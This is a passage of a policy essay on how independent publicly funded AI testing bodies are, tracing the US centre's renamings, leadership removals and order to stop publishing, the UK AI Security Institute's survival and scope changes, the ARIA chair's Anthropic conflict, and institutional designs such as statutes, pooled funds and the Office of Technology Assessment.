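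Most of these writers were not discussing AI, so the table below applies their general views to it. "Yes" means the position would keep the question out of party politics.

| Position | Test results | Likelihood of catastrophe | Acceptable risk | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Traditional division between experts and politicians | Yes | Yes | No | No |
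| Rudner and Douglas | Yes, if scientists state their value judgements | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
| Honest brokers | Yes | Yes, with disagreements reported | No, but experts describe the options | No, but experts describe the options |
| Thoughtful partisans | Only the raw data | No | No | No |

The likelihood of catastrophe is the hardest technical question to keep out of party politics. Politicians have no special ability to estimate it, but experts disagree so widely that a government can in effect choose the answer by choosing the experts. It could appoint only people who put the chance below 1 in 10,000, or only people who put it above one half, without interfering with any tests. A panel that publishes the full range of estimates and the reasons for them is harder to manipulate in this way than one that has to agree on a number.

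The size of the research budget is a political question, like how much risk is acceptable and who pays. Money for alignment research could instead pay for hospitals or lower taxes, and no test result can determine how much voters should give up for it. Researchers can reasonably ask politicians not to interfere with their findings, but they cannot expect public money without a political argument over the amount.

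## Can a publicly funded safety body stay independent?

Politicians can interfere with a safety body without cutting its budget. In 2026 the Trump administration removed one director of the US testing centre, stopped it from publishing its test results and asked its staff to report informally to the White House. The centre's funding stayed at $10 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more stable under three prime ministers, although it has no more legal protection. Both bodies also rely on AI companies to give them models to test, and would still do so if they were protected from ministers.

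### The American centre since 2023

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards but does not regulate companies. Congress passed no law establishing the institute. The institute survived when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, because the department could run it under NIST's existing powers. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon afterwards.

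In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists a new duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty is in tension with the centre's testing, because evidence that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign government justify the rules the centre is supposed to resist.

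Most of the work continued, however. NIST (2025) kept the centre and described it as industry's main point of contact for testing. MacKenzie welcomed the change as the same core mission under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The centre found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent later that year, which supports this view.

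In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as the centre's director. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday because of his time at Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

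A former employee of a company that the centre tests may have a conflict of interest. But the officials were reportedly concerned about Anthropic and not OpenAI, which suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic mattered more than the general problem of hiring from industry.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The centre expanded its testing soon after he arrived. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the centre's acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

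### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. CAISI was still expected to test models and share the results within the government. The administration was worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks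 or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a report that explains how to get a model to help with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But a tester can usually publish how well a model's safeguards worked without publishing the method that defeated them, so this danger is a better reason to remove details than to withhold every report.

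In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd made a related case for publication, telling the White House that CAISI's published findings on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The dispute was therefore not purely partisan. Budd's examples concerned the weaknesses of Chinese models, not American ones, which shows that such findings are the easiest to defend in Washington.

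The centre has continued to publish guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help that people get from an AI system. Such guidance can improve other people's tests, but the public can't learn from it how any particular model performed.

### A second new name and a new channel to the White House

In September 2026 Trump issued an executive order on the term "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI (Talking Points Memo, *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Federal agencies adopted the term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but little else seems to have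 changed. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The more important change came to light in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising CAISSI's staff. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, reports that critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

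Other people think that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has much more money than CAISSI and publishes regularly, so a close relationship with the head of government does not have to stop a testing body from publishing. But the money may not have come from the relationship. Rishi Sunak already took a personal interest in AI safety when he founded the institute, which could explain both the funding and the close relationship.

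CAISSI's arrangement is riskier because it is informal and because the centre no longer publishes its test results. Suppose an adviser asks a testing body to hold back an embarrassing result until after a company's product launch. If the body normally publishes its results within 30 days, outsiders would notice the delay. If it publishes no results, nobody outside the government can tell that one is missing, and an informal request may leave no record for a later investigation to find.

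Closeness has not yet brought CAISSI a larger budget or a permanent director. Authority over AI safety also seems to be moving to other offices. When Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, they wrote to the White House science office and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs a White House task force on super intelligence (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

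### What the House bill would protect

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor was Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, slightly more than AISI's regular budget, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

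The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million, but he did not want the amount to endanger the bill. The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence that both parties want the centre to exist, but weaker evidence that they would pay for a large one, because the committee postponed the argument about money.

Even $20 million is not guaranteed, because an authorisation law only permits a programme and sets its funding level. Congress provides the money through a separate appropriation law, and often provides less than it authorised. For 2024, it authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation but appropriated only about $9 billion. At the same ratio, the centre would get less than $12 million, barely more than it has now.

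A statute would still make the centre harder to close. A president could not abolish it by executive order, and a commerce secretary could not change its legal duties with a press release. Congress would have to vote to do either. But a law that only established the centre and authorised its budget would not have saved Burns's job or prevented the order to stop publishing. To protect against both, Congress would need to give the director a fixed term, limit the reasons for dismissal, and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation by a deadline.

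Legal duties help only if somebody enforces them. The administration dismissed the researchers working on the National Climate Assessment even though the law requires the government to produce it. Congress or a private group could sue an agency that failed to publish a required evaluation of a model, but the company might have replaced the model by the time a court ruled.

The committee vote is the latest reported step for Obernolte's bill, which the full House, the Senate and the president must still approve. The first fiscal year it would cover, 2027, began in October 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take office in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Congress could also pass its contents as part of Obernolte's wider package with Lori Trahan, but the popular proposal to protect the centre would then depend on the much more disputed proposal to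 override state AI laws.

### How AISI has survived

AISI has no founding statute either. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its leaders, budget and subject matter without a new law. It has still lasted under Sunak, a Conservative, and his Labour successors Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. But the governing party has changed only once in that time, and Labour already supported the institute's work, so nobody knows how AISI would fare under a government that opposed it.

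Ministers have changed what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works on. In February 2025, days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI continued to study loss of control and opened the Alignment Project five months later, so the change did little harm to research on existential risk. But a minister could also drop alignment from the institute's work by announcement, as Kyle did with bias.

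The clearest recent sign of AISI's candour is a letter that its directors sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems. AISI published the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), on its website the next day, and the prime minister's office also published it. CAISSI published no evaluations in the same months.

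The letter was also useful to Burnham. On the day it was published, he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His office put his statement and the letter online within about ten minutes of each other. The episode shows that AISI can give ministers alarming advice in public when they want to warn people about AI. A better test of its independence would be a finding that contradicted the government, such as that a model ministers had just bought for the civil service was unsafe.

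### The argument over AISI's role

By October 2026 people in Britain were asking whether advice and testing were enough. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead on AI regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. Taylor asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. The gaps listed in its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), include having no legal powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop dangerous activity.

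In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that AISI should do more than test models before release. They want it to support Britain's "assurance" industry, the firms that sell independent checks of AI systems, and to help set the standard these firms must meet to win government contracts. They also want more research on verification and on tracing the actions of AI agents, but they warn against AISI becoming a research funder because that would stretch its technical staff too thinly.

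The two proposals would affect AISI's independence differently. Legal powers would free it from relying on companies' goodwill, but its decisions could then cost those companies a lot of money, giving them more reason to lobby ministers against it. Supporting the assurance industry would give AISI an interest in the success of firms whose work it ought to judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri partly avoid this problem by leaving certification to a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service.

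### Independence from companies

A testing body can be free from political pressure and still depend on the companies it tests. According to Gizmodo, the June 2026 executive order leaves American testing voluntary. Companies may give the federal government access up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

A tester that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to keep its criticism mild or private. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a result for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. The tester can reduce the problem by publishing the terms of its access and naming any company that refuses access, and a law requiring access would reduce it more.

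In September 2026, AISI's access to new models turned out to depend on the US government as well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would be harder to enforce for a model that a company had not yet released or used only inside its American offices. If the US government also forbade a company to share a model with AISI, the company would have to choose between breaking American law and leaving the British market.

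OpenAI and the other companies behind the Alignment Project could use their say over proposals to steer grants towards research that helps their products. They could not do this if they paid into a common pool and let others choose the projects.

Some companies want the public bodies that test their models to be stronger. OpenAI called for more support for the American centre a week before the Wall Street Journal reported the order to stop publishing. The company may sincerely want better testing, but it also benefits if a government body with no power to block a release reassures customers about its models.

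### The ARIA chair and Anthropic

A public body that takes no company money can still have a conflict of interest through the people who run it. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme. He previously helped set up AISI and advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain ARIA's chair.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she calls the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict could be too serious to manage through recusal (stepping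 aside from particular decisions). She gave the minister until 18 September to reply.

Recusal would work well if ARIA were deciding whether to give Anthropic a grant, because Clifford could leave the room. It works less well for the knowledge a chair picks up in the role. A chair may learn which research ARIA plans to fund next, which teams have made progress and which have failed. An AI company would find this useful, and Clifford will still know it when he starts work at Anthropic. ARIA and Anthropic also both back the Alignment Project, so their interests overlap in alignment research as well as in ordinary AI products.

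None of this proves that Clifford has favoured Anthropic or passed on any information, and people with experience of AI companies can help a public funder choose better projects. But his case looks odd beside that of Burns, who lost a public job after a few days, reportedly because he used to work at Anthropic. A current job at a company creates a more serious conflict than a past one. A consistent rule would let public bodies hire people from AI companies after a waiting period, but would bar the leaders of those bodies from working for an AI company while in post.

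ARIA also shows that protecting a body from ministers does little to prevent company influence. Unlike AISI, it has its own Act of Parliament, under which ministers cannot dissolve it for its first ten years. The same Act exempts ARIA from freedom of information requests, so journalists have more difficulty investigating its dealings with companies.

### What different designs protect against

The American and British cases suggest that a government can weaken a safety body by closing it, cutting its funding, removing its leaders or suppressing its findings. The table compares how well six designs guard against each of these threats.

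| Design | Closure | Budget cuts | Removal of leaders | Suppression of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency established by statute | Strong | Weak | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
| Board with members from both parties | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Multi-year fund | Moderate | Strong until the money runs out | None | None |
| Peer-reviewed grants at arm's length from ministers | Moderate | Weak | Strong for the researchers | Strong |
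| Federally funded research centre | Moderate until its contract ends | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| International pooled fund | Strong | Depends on the largest contributor | Strong | Moderate |

A statute gives a public body more protection in the United States, where repeal usually takes votes from both parties, than in Britain. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally repeal a statute without other parties' votes, including the one that protects ARIA.

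Multi-year funds protect long projects from annual budget fights. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a programme to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other attacks. Companies could start work on a product knowing the government would have money to buy it. But later Congresses moved some of the money to other purposes. A similar fund for alignment research would let a doctoral student finish a degree under a hostile government, but it would not stop that government from choosing a director who spent the money on something else.

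Experts choose which projects receive peer-reviewed grants, and the researchers work for universities or non-profits, so a minister cannot dismiss them and would find it hard to stop them from publishing. In Britain, the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to respect the principle that experts should judge individual research proposals. But a funder can still cancel a grant after its reviewers approve it, as the US National Science Foundation did with grants for misinformation research in 2025. Grants also suit theoretical research better than tests of unreleased models, because a company may share a model with one trusted institute but not with sixty university teams.

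Universities, non-profits and companies run federally funded research centres under contract with government agencies, usually for up to five years at a time. RAND runs one for the Department of Homeland Security, and the California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such centres can pay more than the civil service and can see secret government data. The White House could not have removed Burns so easily from one of these centres, because the contractor would have employed him. But the sponsoring agency decides what a centre studies and can often restrict what it publishes, so a centre might have obeyed the June 2026 order just as CAISI did.

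Pooled funds spread the political risk across countries. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has worked this way since 1954, and its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income. If ten countries paid equal shares of an AI safety fund, the fund would lose a tenth of its budget if one left. But if the G7 countries paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the United States would supply more than half the budget, and its withdrawal would leave the fund with less than half. The September dispute over AISI's access also shows that even a well-funded international body could lack American models to test.

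### The Office of Technology Assessment

The best test of a bipartisan board is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board and chose its director for a six-year term. The president had no control over the OTA.

At first, the board could not prevent some conservatives from suspecting that the office served Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who was the board's first chairman. Over time, the office earned a reputation for balance among members of both parties. Its staff consulted panels that included people with opposing interests, and their reports usually described several policy options without recommending one, which is close to the role of Pielke's honest broker. The office produced about 750 reports and other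 studies, some of which annoyed powerful people. In 1984, for example, it published a paper that cast serious doubt on President Reagan's hope of a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles.

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised to cut the cost of Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment had a budget of about $22 million a year, and few voters had heard of it. Some Republicans, led by Amo Houghton of New York, tried to save it, but Congress stopped its funding and it closed in September 1995. The office still had a bipartisan board when it ran out of money, and Congress never repealed the law that created it.

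The board did most of what its designers could expect. It let members of each party challenge biased work before publication, and no president could dismiss the director. But it could not make the office popular enough to survive a round of budget cuts. Neutrality may have made the office easier to close, since it gave neither party a policy victory to defend. The office's larger studies also often took more than a year. Some members considered that too slow for legislation, and it would be far too slow for testing AI models.

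The OTA belonged to Congress, but CAISSI is part of the executive branch, so if CAISSI had a bipartisan board, a president might try to dismiss the members from the other party. In 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the Supreme Court allowed him to keep them out of office while their case continued. A law that reserves seats for both parties gives little protection if the president can leave some of those seats empty.

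Congress could instead give some of the work to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has carried out technology assessments since 2002. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss that person without Congress. Members of both parties use the GAO's audits constantly, so it has more defenders than the OTA had. It could check whether CAISI had changed or withheld a finding if CAISI kept proper records, but it lacks a large laboratory for testing models itself.

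A government could also split testing and research funding between two bodies. An agency with a fixed-term director and a legal duty to publish summaries could test models, which requires confidential information and the companies' cooperation. A second body with several years' funding could award peer-reviewed grants for alignment research, which requires neither. A government that wanted to stop both would have to act against each, which would be harder to do quietly. The drawbacks are some duplicated staff and slower coordination in an emergency, when the testers and researchers would most need to work together.
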